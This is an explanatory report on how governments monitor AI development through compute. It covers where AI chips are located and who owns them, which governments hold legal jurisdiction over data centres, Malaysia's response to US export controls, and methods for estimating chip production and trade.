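# Government monitoring of AI development under unequal access to compute

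## What a monitoring office does, and where the world's AI compute lies

Governments monitor AI development to find out who is building advanced AI, with what resources, and what the resulting systems can do. A monitoring office is any government body that collects, checks and interprets this information, whether it is a new agency or a few analysts inside an old one. Most AI development happens in private companies, so the office must work largely from outside. It can read research papers and try out products. It can also look at hardware, because training an advanced model takes a very large number of specialised chips in data centres that draw megawatts of power, and chips and buildings are easier to find than algorithms.

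Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, a much smaller share are in China, and most countries have almost none. Monitoring offices in different countries therefore start from very different positions, and it is unclear whether any of them can observe or influence AI development in many countries when so few countries have the hardware.

### The vocabulary of compute

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. It is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal places. A model is essentially a huge set of numbers, called parameters. In a training run, a developer fits those numbers to data by making many small corrections on connected chips, often for weeks or months. The total FLOP roughly indicates the size of the run. Our World in Data's public dataset *Notable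 AI models* adds together the compute for each model's initial training and later fine-tuning. Where the developer has not published a total, it uses estimates based on the hardware and how long it ran. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached at the time, so the standard keeps rising. Using a trained model to answer users' requests, which engineers call inference, also takes compute.

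FLOP totals describe work done. An office that wants to know how much work a country *could* do needs a unit of capacity, and AI chips differ too much for a plain count. The usual solution is the H100-equivalent, after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database from a research group that publishes estimates of the AI industry's inputs, defines it this way:

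H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit speed)

8-bit is a compact number format now common in AI work. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The H100-equivalent is based on chips' specifications on paper, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that real performance can differ from them. The difference can be large. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. The index behind the first figure also includes memory and communication between chips. Counting only H100-equivalents would have missed much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

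### A proposal from 2021

The idea of a standing monitoring office predates the current race for chips. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) opens with cases in which companies put facial recognition and video-faking tools on the market before governments understood what the tools did. Governments usually responded by convening expert panels, which was too slow and too occasional. They used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but they had no routine numbers for AI, although the field produces plenty of data to collect.

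Whittlestone and Clark use "measurement" to mean gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and "monitoring" to mean doing so repeatedly to detect changes. Their example is facial recognition. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred systems and found that performance differed markedly between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such results continuously rather than from periodic audits like this one, partly because companies keep updating their systems after each test.

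The paper proposed that governments monitor both the AI systems already in use and the research that would produce the next ones. For systems in use, governments would track bias, robustness, potential for misuse and the rate of adoption in each industry. For research, they could track benchmark scores, publication counts and the inputs of talent, data and compute. Compute is a fairly minor item in the paper, but the reason for including it still holds. Language models trained with more compute tended to have more potential for both benefit and harm, so a government that knew where large amounts of compute were in use would know early which developers were likely to have powerful systems. The paper suggested estimating compute use from the developers' own papers.

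Universities and think tanks already publish indexes of AI progress, but Whittlestone and Clark thought government should also do this work itself. In-house monitoring would fit the decisions policymakers need to make, build up a group of officials who understand the technology, and produce tools that government could adapt to new purposes without an outside contract. Outside institutes also tend to lack official data about countries, and some of them do not last. The paper allows for contractors, provided that government sets the objectives and keeps the core datasets. It also warns against creating a measurement body that no decision-maker listens to. To avoid this, it suggests small pilot projects, each answering a request from a particular department.

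The proposal was modest on one point that matters a good deal now. Whittlestone and Clark did not ask for privileged access to companies. Government analysts would examine what was commercially available and would seek nothing "beyond the information a standard customer could expect to get". They made an exception for national security, where they expected monitoring to draw on classified data and on confidential exchanges with industry about emerging threats. (Clark worked at Anthropic, one of the companies such an office would watch.)

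An office that hopes to see frontier development *before* release needs more than customer access and published papers. A customer first gets a model on the day it goes on sale, when the training run is over and the developer may have been using the model internally for some time. Standard customers don't learn how many chips the run occupies, what the half-trained model can already do, or what the developer's own tests found. Reading papers also fails once a developer stops publishing its compute figures. The office then needs a legal power to demand information, the developer's voluntary cooperation, or evidence it can gather without either. Chips and data centres provide evidence of that last kind, which is a large part of why compute, once marginal to the subject, is now central to it.

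### Observing and managing

Whittlestone and Clark hoped that monitoring would inform decisions and give governments more influence over the field of AI, but the influence they described was mostly gentle. A government might publish a ranking of the fairest systems and let companies compete for the top places, or run a competition in an area it wanted to advance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* goes further and sets out three ways policymakers can use compute: to make AI development visible to regulators, to direct resources towards beneficial work, and to enforce restrictions on irresponsible or malicious uses. The second and third go beyond observing AI development to managing it.

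Observation requires information, which crosses borders fairly easily through customs records, published estimates and messages from partner offices abroad. Management requires power over the developer, the chips, or a market where the developer wants to sell. A government can easily have one without the other. A small country may know that a data centre abroad is large enough for a frontier training run but have no means of affecting what happens there. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China without knowing what any particular chip would have been used to compute.

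### Shares by country and by company

How much a monitoring office can hope to see and manage depends heavily on where the chips are. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. The estimate dates from 27 October 2026 and rests mainly on customs records.

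Leaving out everything before 2022 makes little difference, because most of the stock was sold recently. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace had held throughout, the latest year's sales would make up 60% of all the computing power ever sold, and the latest two years' sales 84%. At that rate, a register that was complete on New Year's Day and never updated would cover about 40% of the stock a year later.

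The American share seems to be rising. A Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), gives Epoch AI's figure for the first half of 2026 alone as 78%. It also gives China about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, against the 10% by computing power, which would mean that the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. These figures are second-hand, and the article wrongly places Epoch AI at the University of Washington, so they deserve some caution. But they are close to an earlier Epoch AI estimate, made by a different method, that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of GPU clusters (groups of connected AI chips) as of May 2025, and China 15%. Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in conventional supercomputing, had become marginal.

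The Chinese share is the less certain of the two numbers. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025, and its median estimate would be roughly a third of all the compute in China.

Ownership is about as concentrated as location. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American hyperscalers, companies that own very large data centres, and all but Meta rent theirs out. The similarity between this 71% and the 72% for the United States is a coincidence, because the five companies have data centres in many countries and many chips in the United States belong to other owners.

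A chip's owner and its user are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute on which they train and run their models. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's, and it counts the chips as the suppliers'. The owners also use many chips for their own products, for instance to choose which advertisements and posts people see. Epoch AI found in 2026 that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading frontier developers. A monitoring office that knows who owns the chips therefore still has to ask the owners who uses them and for what.

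AI compute is less concentrated when counted by building. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026), which draws on Epoch AI's data, reports that as of July 2026 a little over sixty very large AI data centres, some of them still under construction, accounted for about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. China had three of the top sixty. Sixty sites is a short list for any inspectorate, but inspecting only those would miss nearly three-quarters of the compute.

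A company's machines may be in a different country from its headquarters. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divided the AI supply chain into 137 elements and recorded which countries held a position in each, either through companies headquartered there or through activity on their territory. Switzerland held nine positions through its companies and one through activity on its territory, while Vietnam held one and four respectively. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of connection is enough to establish government control, which depends on the laws that apply to a given data centre and its owner.

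### Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

Most countries are grouped together in the remaining 18%. The best-known attempt to tell them apart is *Compute North vs. Compute South*, a 2024 conference paper by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins. The paper lists every "cloud region", a group of linked data centres near a city that a customer can choose when renting, shown on the websites and customer interfaces of six cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) in October 2023. There were 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered GPUs, the type of chip behind most AI work. China had 27 of the GPU regions, the United States 22, and the rest of the world 52.

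They then looked at which chips each region offered. Nine regions had the H100, the best chip available at the time, with eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. China's regions ran mostly on the V100, a chip from 2017. They sorted countries on this basis. A country with H100s or A100s, the flagship model of 2020, had hardware suited to training, while one with only V100s could run finished models but would struggle to train large ones.

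| Group | Countries, October 2023 | Chips in local cloud regions | What the government could control through them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | 17: the United States, China and 15 others | A100 or H100 | Which models developers may train there |
| Compute South | 13 | V100 only | Which models companies may run there |
| Compute Desert | All others | None | Nothing |

The names mostly follow the division between rich and poor countries, but India is in the Compute North and Switzerland is in the Compute South. The Compute Desert contains several rich states along with the poorest. Lehdonvirta and colleagues expect the rich ones to cope, since they can build their own machines or use their diplomatic influence. Poor countries in the Desert have few such prospects.

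The census has limits, which its authors acknowledge. They counted regions rather than chips, so a region with a handful of A100s counts as much as one with thousands. Cloud companies treat the quantities as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts interviewed could or would supply a number. The experts generally agreed, though, that American regions were probably larger, in which case the real gap is wider than the map shows. The census also leaves out Google's own chips, private clusters and government machines. Finland therefore falls into the Desert, although the town of Kajaani hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs. The data are also three years old, and the stock of AI computing power more than doubles every year.

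So the three groups are more useful as categories than as a current map. Their thresholds are also low. A single A100 region put Sweden in the Compute North, but a compute hub, meaning a country with enough advanced chips to train a frontier model, needs far more. Low-compute countries, those with few or no advanced chips, include the whole Compute South as it stood in 2023 and nearly all of the Desert.

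The best chips are concentrated in a few places, and export controls explain China's position but hardly Brazil's. One possible explanation is that new chips reach Nvidia's home market first and spread from there, in which case the gap should narrow with time. The other, which came up in the interviews, is economies of scale. Few customers do ambitious training, so a cloud company gains by building "a few super units", in one expert's words, rather than spreading the capacity around. Developers elsewhere can send their training work to the United States with little loss of performance. Running a finished model is different, because a voice assistant becomes annoying if its answers have to cross an ocean. This would explain why the older chips are more widely spread. The American share was still growing in 2026, which fits economies of scale better than a delay in the spread of new chips.

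### Chips, rental and staff

If developers can train models on chips abroad, a country without chips may still have AI development. A company in the Compute Desert can rent processors in Virginia. Epoch AI noted that the American export rules in force in April 2026 generally allowed even Chinese customers to rent compute located outside China, subject to restrictions on end use and a check against sanctions lists. Access to rented compute is also unequal, because it depends on money and on the rules of the countries where the chips are, but it is distributed differently from the chips themselves.

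When a developer works in one country and its chips are in another, the evidence a monitor needs is split between two governments. The developer's government can summon its managers and read its accounts, but has no data centre to inspect. The government hosting the chips can find the building and perhaps measure its power draw, but the customer is abroad under another legal system. Each government's monitoring office may have correct information and still miss a training run that the two would have recognised together.

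A shortage of specialist staff is a separate problem, which counts of chips or cloud regions don't measure. On the figures above, an official who compared countries by number of chips would credit China with nearly twice its actual share of computing power. One who read Epoch AI's ownership data as a record of use would conclude that OpenAI has hardly any compute. An office with no specialists will make these basic mistakes. A country can host a large foreign-owned data centre without employing anyone who could interpret its records, while a government with no chips can still hire good analysts. Whittlestone and Clark thought that a minimal version of their scheme could begin with extra money for a team already doing similar work in an existing agency. Analysts cost far less than data centres, so the shortage of staff is probably the easiest gap for a low-compute country to narrow.

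## Establishing which government can demand information about a data centre

A monitoring office can find out how many chips a data centre holds or who rents them only if someone is legally obliged to tell it. Several governments can often impose that obligation on the same site, because the land, the operator, the chips, the tenant and the developer training a model there may each fall under a different country's law.

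International law gives a state several grounds for claiming jurisdiction, and two matter most for data centres. The territorial principle covers conduct on a state's soil or with substantial effects there, and the nationality principle covers its citizens and companies, even when they act abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, use the term "jurisdictional hook" for a legal basis that lets a government claim authority over matters otherwise outside its reach, such as a data centre that a domestic company runs abroad. They warn that a claim does not guarantee control, because whether a government gets the records or stops the work depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and existing agreements with other states. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty, meaning jurisdiction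 and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the ability to observe what a system is doing and act on it.

A government also needs a statute to demand information. Jurisdiction entitles it to pass a law that makes operators report, but until it does, its officials can only ask. Liu and Turobov make this distinction in their review of 117 policy documents, using "monitor" for policies that survey or assess an activity without imposing obligations and "require" for policies that impose duties such as reporting.

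### What each government can compel

Only the host government can send inspectors into a data centre. It can also seize equipment with a court order, ask the electricity supplier for consumption records and, as a last resort, shut the site down. Inspectors can count racks and read serial numbers, but they can learn little from the racks about what the chips are computing, and the customer records may be at a head office in another country.

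The operator's home government can order that head office to produce customer lists, invoices and usage logs from the company's sites worldwide. It can also forbid the company to serve a particular customer, which would interrupt that customer's training run wherever the chips are. It can't inspect a data centre abroad unless the host government agrees. The information it can get from the company depends on the type of business. A cloud company owns the chips and meters their use by account, but a colocation company rents space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own chips, and may know little about a tenant's work beyond how much electricity it uses.

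The United States also has a claim to information through its export rules on chips. These rules cover advanced chips made with American technology, even when a factory in Taiwan makes them and a company in a third country resells them. Before shipment, officials can make a licence conditional on information about the buyer and the end user. They have less leverage after delivery, because they usually need the host country's agreement to visit, and Nvidia doesn't ordinarily know how a chip it sold two years ago is being used.

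The tenant's home government can demand the rental contract and the tenant's accounts, which show how much compute the tenant bought and for how long. If the tenant is a reseller, the accounts also identify the developer, who may be in yet another country. The developer's government can question the people who know what the training run is for. It can require a report on the run, the developer's own test results or access to the model. However, it must rely on the developer's account of how much hardware is involved unless the operator or the host confirms it.

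Few countries hold all of these positions. By Liu and Turobov's count, Switzerland takes part in the AI supply chain mostly through its companies and Vietnam mostly through its territory. A Swiss monitoring office would therefore spend much of its time writing to head offices about work done abroad. A Vietnamese office would have sites to visit, including plants that package and test chips, but for most of the activities there it would find no supplier headquartered in Vietnam to write to.

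### How far American operators extend American reach

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how much of the world's computing capacity the nationality principle adds to what the United States already has on its own soil. In mid-2024 they used a standard question to ask Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects" such as data centres, supercomputers or national clouds. Where the tool found nothing clear, they searched Google and trade databases. They checked every entry by hand and counted 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with a recorded value of $360 billion.

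A company counted as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied hardware or money. Most projects did not disclose their chips, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
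| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but almost half of the investment, so their projects were much larger than average. To get a worldwide figure, Richardson and colleagues took an estimate from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54% of the world's capacity is in the United States, and added the American-operated share of the rest:

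0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

On this estimate, the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's computing capacity, or 80% using the 56% share for AI projects instead of 48%. Richardson and colleagues call this a rough initial estimate, and it could be too low or too high. It could be too low because the formula counts none of the 36% of investment with no identified operator as American. American companies had about 75% of the value of projects with a known operator, and using that share would raise the worldwide figure to nearly 90%. The estimate could be too high because public information is scarce on Chinese data centres, which are the least likely to have an American operator. Asking about "sovereign" projects may also have favoured ones that governments advertise over ordinary commercial ones.

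The 54% is probably too low for AI. Epoch AI's October 2026 shares place 72% of AI compute in the United States, 10% in China and 18% elsewhere. If American companies operate 56% of the compute elsewhere and none in China, the figure rises to about 82%. That is close to the original 80%, but most of it now comes from territory. Operators add only about ten percentage points, compared with 26 in the original AI calculation.

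Richardson and colleagues report that foreign companies operated about 53% of the investment, but this figure is too high because it includes everything that Chinese companies ran inside China, where they are not foreign. Chinese operators had only about 1% of the investment outside China, which brings the foreign share down to roughly 49%.

For most host governments, the foreign power with a claim on local data centres is either the United States or China, and seldom both. Among investments with a known American or Chinese operator, all came from American companies in 26 countries and from Chinese companies in eight, several of them in Africa. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had a mix. More than $10 billion of projects in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa had no identifiable American or Chinese operator. The American claim on these projects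 rests on their chips, since every AI project with identifiable GPUs used American designs.

### Territory, provider and chip

The 775 projects came from news reports and announcements. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu instead used the cloud companies' own listings, following the method of the 2023 census that the terms Compute North and Compute South come from. They added three European companies (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud) to the census's six American and Chinese ones, and the nine represent about 70% of the global public cloud market. They divided "compute sovereignty" into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips.

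ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers found 225 cloud regions, 132 of which had AI chips. Those 132 were located in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training. The United States had 26 of the AI regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

At the second level, American companies ran 87 of the AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Since 26 of the regions are in the United States, American companies must run at least 61 abroad, or 58% of all the AI regions outside the country. This is close to the 56% of AI investment in the review of 775 projects. One figure comes from counting regions and the other from adding up dollars, so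 their agreement is encouraging, but both methods are more likely to miss small companies than large, well-publicised ones.

Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a chart based on the Oxford research, puts American chipmakers' share above 95%, and only the United States and China have domestic chip suppliers.

A country's position can change a good deal from one level to the next. Brazil hosts AI compute, but none of the nine cloud companies is Brazilian, so in this census it has only territory. Its government can inspect the buildings, but it may have to go through a foreign company's local subsidiary to get customer records, and it has no say in which chips arrive. ITPro reports that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have data centres on their territory that are controlled by domestic cloud companies. The researchers caution that their census leaves out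 small local providers, which may matter in their home markets. A monitoring office can also reach these operators most easily under domestic law.

Anyone can repeat the territorial part of this exercise. *AI compute* explains how the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, now collects such data automatically by querying seven providers' public interfaces. As in the 2023 census, the results show which chips a customer can rent in each place but not how many there are. To get the quantities, an office would need the provider's consent or a legal demand.

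### Orders that cross borders and laws that block them

The best-known law for obtaining records held abroad is the US CLOUD Act of 2018. It lets US investigators order an American company to hand over data even if the servers are in another country, according to the online essay *Sovereign Compute*. Many European customers had assumed that data stored in Frankfurt or Paris was under European law alone. In June 2025, Microsoft France confirmed under oath at a French Senate hearing that it could not guarantee this, even for data stored in France under a "sovereign" product.

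The CLOUD Act is of limited use to an office monitoring AI development. It serves criminal investigations, so the authorities ask about a particular account and need a warrant, court order or subpoena. It does not let a regulator ask every cloud company for a list of its largest customers, and a general duty to report large training runs would need a separate law. The Act also covers only data that the company possesses or controls. A cloud company can produce its billing and usage records, but a colocation landlord has no access to files on a tenant's machines.

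Other countries have laws that restrict compliance with foreign demands for information. A French statute of 1968, widened in 1980, makes it an offence to supply commercial or technical information for use in foreign proceedings except through treaty channels. The EU's data protection regulation restricts transfers of personal data ordered by foreign courts. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. The French and Chinese laws are more likely to obstruct a monitoring office, because the number of chip-hours a company bought is not usually personal data.

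An operator that cannot obey both an order and a blocking law has to break one of them or persuade a judge to lift the order. The CLOUD Act sets out a procedure for asking an American court to cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law, but only for the laws of countries that have signed an agreement with the United States, such as Britain and Australia. For other countries, judges apply general principles about respecting foreign law, and the outcome is harder to predict.

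Cloud companies have tried to reassure customers with technical and organisational changes. *What cloud sovereignty really means* (Rogers, 2026) describes how several American providers launched "sovereign public cloud" products in 2025 that aim to keep data and operations within European borders. Versions of these products have existed since 2020. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the earlier ones offered local storage and more control over what the provider could access, and some promised staff based in the region, though not necessarily citizens of it. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concluded that such products can increase domestic control but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign companies.

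If a provider cannot read its customer's files, no government can obtain them by ordering the provider to hand them over. This protects a European customer from American investigators, but it also means a European monitoring office can't get the files from the provider. The provider still has to bill the customer, so it should still have records of how much compute the customer used.

### A data centre in Malaysia

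If a Singaporean company owns a data centre in Malaysia, fills it with American-designed chips and rents it to a Chinese developer for a training run, four governments are involved.

| Government | Legal route | What it could learn | What it could not get by this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Territory: permits, customs declarations, search powers | The site's power supply, the chips imported, the local subsidiary's records | Contracts and accounts held only in Singapore; the developer's plans |
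| Singapore | Nationality of the owner: company law, tax law, court orders | Who pays the rent, how many chips the owner bought, who controls the company | Entry to the building |
| United States | Export rules on the chips | Nvidia's sales records, the end user named in a licence application | An inspection without Malaysia's consent; a record of what the chips computed |
| China | Nationality of the developer | The purpose of the run, the compute the developer reports, the finished model | A check of the hardware on site |

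The four governments could reconstruct nearly the whole training run if they pooled their information, but each might know only part of it. Malaysian officials might see a heavily used data centre leased under a Singaporean name, while Chinese officials might hear about the model from a developer that was vague about where it was trained. The CLOUD Act would probably not help the United States, because no American company operates anything in the chain. If Amazon ran the same data centre, American investigators could demand the account records.

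The sharpest conflict would be between the United States and China. The United States could threaten to cut off the Singaporean owner's supply of new chips unless it identifies its customer and explains the customer's work. The owner would ask the developer, but Chinese law might forbid the developer to hand over logs and other records stored in China for a foreign investigation. That ban would not cover copies stored in Malaysia. If the owner stopped serving the developer to satisfy the United States, it could face a claim in a Chinese court under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021. The United States could also come into conflict with Malaysia if it demanded that a Malaysian data centre turn away a tenant whom Malaysian law allows it to serve.

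A similar arrangement came to public attention in November 2026. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese firm Alibaba at a data centre belonging to YTL in the Malaysian state of Johor. Speedmatrix is a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed was used to get round export controls, and the company denies the allegations. Different companies controlled the building and the chips, which adds a landlord to the chain above.

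Malaysia had the strongest territorial claim but lacked a suitable law. On 12 November its trade minister said the government was considering one that would let it monitor data centres' operations, including their use of advanced chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). The plan relies on electricity consumption to reveal undeclared chips, and *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* (Tom's Hardware) identifies the lack of physical audits as a weakness. Meanwhile, Malaysia was working with Singapore and the United States against chip smuggling (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026).

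The minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that he wanted to see shipping manifests before accusing anyone. A manifest would help if somebody had moved the chips to China, but not if the chips had stayed in Johor and the customer had used them over the internet. American rules generally allowed such rentals in April 2026, but the restrictions announced in November cover remote access as well as exports, according to Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). To check compliance, Malaysia would need the operators' customer records.

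Malaysia chose to cooperate with the American demands, so their possible conflict with Malaysian law did not escalate. Johari told operators to comply with the American rules and promised to inform all 117 approved data centre projects, though he was still asking Washington what the rules required of companies that serve third parties. Malaysia had a lot of investment at stake. It had attracted 123.5 billion ringgit in data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of the year, as Mustaffa reports, and bankers told Teoh's newspaper that about half of the financing deals for upcoming projects had stalled.

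On 23 November the US Commerce Department added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand to its Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. The seven included Speedmatrix, according to *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026). The next day Malaysia's investment authorities said they would advise every data centre operator in the country not to host the seven, lease them space or provide them services. *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (Malaysiakini, 2026) reports that one large operator, DayOne, had dropped Speedmatrix as a customer by 3 December.

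A refusal of service in Malaysia came ten days after an American listing, without a new Malaysian law or a public finding about what the chips had computed. Refusing service may make it harder to find out what they computed, since an operator that drops a customer stops collecting records about it. A government that wants this information should order the operator to preserve its records before ordering it to drop the customer.

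## Counting AI chips as they cross borders

A monitoring office can start counting chips before any data centre operator has answered its questions. A handful of companies design the world's advanced AI chips, factories in Taiwan package nearly all of them, and most of the finished chips cross at least one border on the way to a data centre. For any country, the sum is:

chips in the country = imports + domestic production − re-exports − chips taken out of service

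Analysts have to estimate each of these from figures that companies and customs services publish for other purposes. The estimates are fairly reliable where nobody has a reason to hide chips, but much less reliable for China.

### Estimating production

Most chip designers don't disclose how many AI chips they sell, but listed companies have to report their revenue. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, Epoch AI, 2025) therefore estimates Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales by dividing revenue by price. AMD took in more than $5 billion from AI chips in 2024, and its leading model that year sold for between $10,000 and $15,000. If $5 billion had come from that model alone, AMD would have sold between 333,000 and 500,000 chips. The full calculation splits each quarter's revenue between several models and repeats the division many times with different plausible prices to produce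 a range.

Companies that design chips for their own data centres have no sales revenue that analysts can divide by a price per chip. Google buys its chips through Broadcom, which reported $12.2 billion of AI revenue for its 2024 financial year and told investors that custom chips bring in 65–70% of such revenue, or roughly $8 billion to $8.5 billion. The analysts then have to estimate Google's share and the price per chip. For Amazon, they started from two campuses in Indiana and Mississippi, which held about 1.3 million of its Trainium2 chips in January 2026. Other evidence suggested that this was about half of all those installed, so they put the total at roughly 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 million to 3 million.

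Component supply provides a check on these numbers. Every advanced AI chip uses some of the world's limited supply of logic wafers, high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins the two, and Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains how to convert chip volumes into each. If a revenue estimate implies more packaging than the factories could have done, the estimate is too high. The check works better for the whole industry than for one customer. In early 2025, for example, Morgan Stanley used packaging allocations to predict that Amazon would get 1.1 million to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year, but Epoch AI's researchers now think it got about 2 million.

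China's production is the hardest to estimate, because the analysts have no useful accounts for Huawei's chips and have to compare outside guesses. For 2025, the broker Bernstein put Huawei's output at 700,000 AI chips and the research firm SemiAnalysis at about 805,000, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000. The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Huawei had also been using processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and imported memory. As You and colleagues settled on about 600,000 of Huawei's newer 910C chips and 200,000 of the older 910B, the conversion to H100-equivalents is easy to follow. A 910C performs about 1,550 trillion 8-bit operations per second and a 910B about 680 trillion, against roughly 1,980 trillion for an H100:

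(600,000 × 0.78) + (200,000 × 0.34) ≈ 540,000 H100-equivalents

Their own model, which also allows for uncertainty in the specifications, gives 530,000, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

Estimates of China's domestic chip output depend on what counts as Chinese-made. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that an American licensing rule could let China import up to a million chips, nearly all of them H200s. Together they would provide about four times the AI computing power China could produce domestically in the same year. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same 8-bit speed, so IFP's comparison implies a domestic output of around 250,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's figure for Huawei in 2025. The two estimates concern different years, but a stricter definition of Chinese-made could account for much of the difference. On either estimate, China makes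 little AI computing power compared with what American companies design. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026.

### Following chips through customs

Customs services classify goods by international product codes, but AI chips have no code of their own. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses code 854231, for processors and controllers, to approximate trade in AI chips, and code 847180, for certain computer equipment, to approximate trade in servers. World imports under these codes in 2023 were $304 billion for chips and $35 billion for servers. The chip figure is little use for counting AI hardware because it includes the processors used in phones, cars and household appliances.

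Server figures are more helpful because AI servers cost so much that a surge stands out even under a broad customs code. Tom's Hardware reported from Taiwanese trade data that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025. Office computers could hardly explain this 550-fold increase.

An analyst needs a price to convert the value into a number of chips. Tom's Hardware gives about $50,000 for a recent top-end Nvidia chip, with eight in a typical server. If all $1.87 billion went to chips at that price, it would buy about 37,000. The dollar value alone doesn't show what the servers contained. The true number could be lower, because the other parts cost money and some of the machines may have had no AI chips, or higher, if the servers contained older and cheaper ones.

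Re-exports cause a different error, double counting. TrendForce's *Malaysia's AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* (2025) notes that Malaysia is a major centre for assembling AI servers. A chip may therefore arrive in Penang from Taiwan, go into a server and leave for Texas. An analyst who adds up imports without subtracting the onward shipment will count the chip in both Malaysia and the United States.

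A low-compute country can do much of this work, because company accounts and trade statistics are public. A small country may be able to count its own chips more accurately than the United States can, since few shipments arrive and customs officers could write down the serial numbers. It can't count a neighbour's chips this way if the neighbour withholds its records.

### Why estimates of China's share disagree

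Epoch AI's two estimates of China's share, 15% in May 2025 and about 10% in October 2026, come from different methods. The earlier one uses a list of known clusters, which covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. The later one uses customs records to trace chips to a location and adds domestic production. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch AI's cluster data, warn that the Chinese figures include only verified systems and are lower bounds. That warning is about the amount of compute in China, and the estimated share can still be too high if the list misses a larger fraction of the compute elsewhere.

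Counting chips by owner gives a different total again. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) presents Chinese customers as one group alongside the American hyperscalers. Such a count should include chips that a Chinese company owns in Malaysia and exclude foreign-owned chips in China. The Johor chips described in the previous section would belong to Malaysia by location and to a Singaporean group by ownership, although their reported user was Alibaba. A list of known clusters would omit them until a journalist found them.

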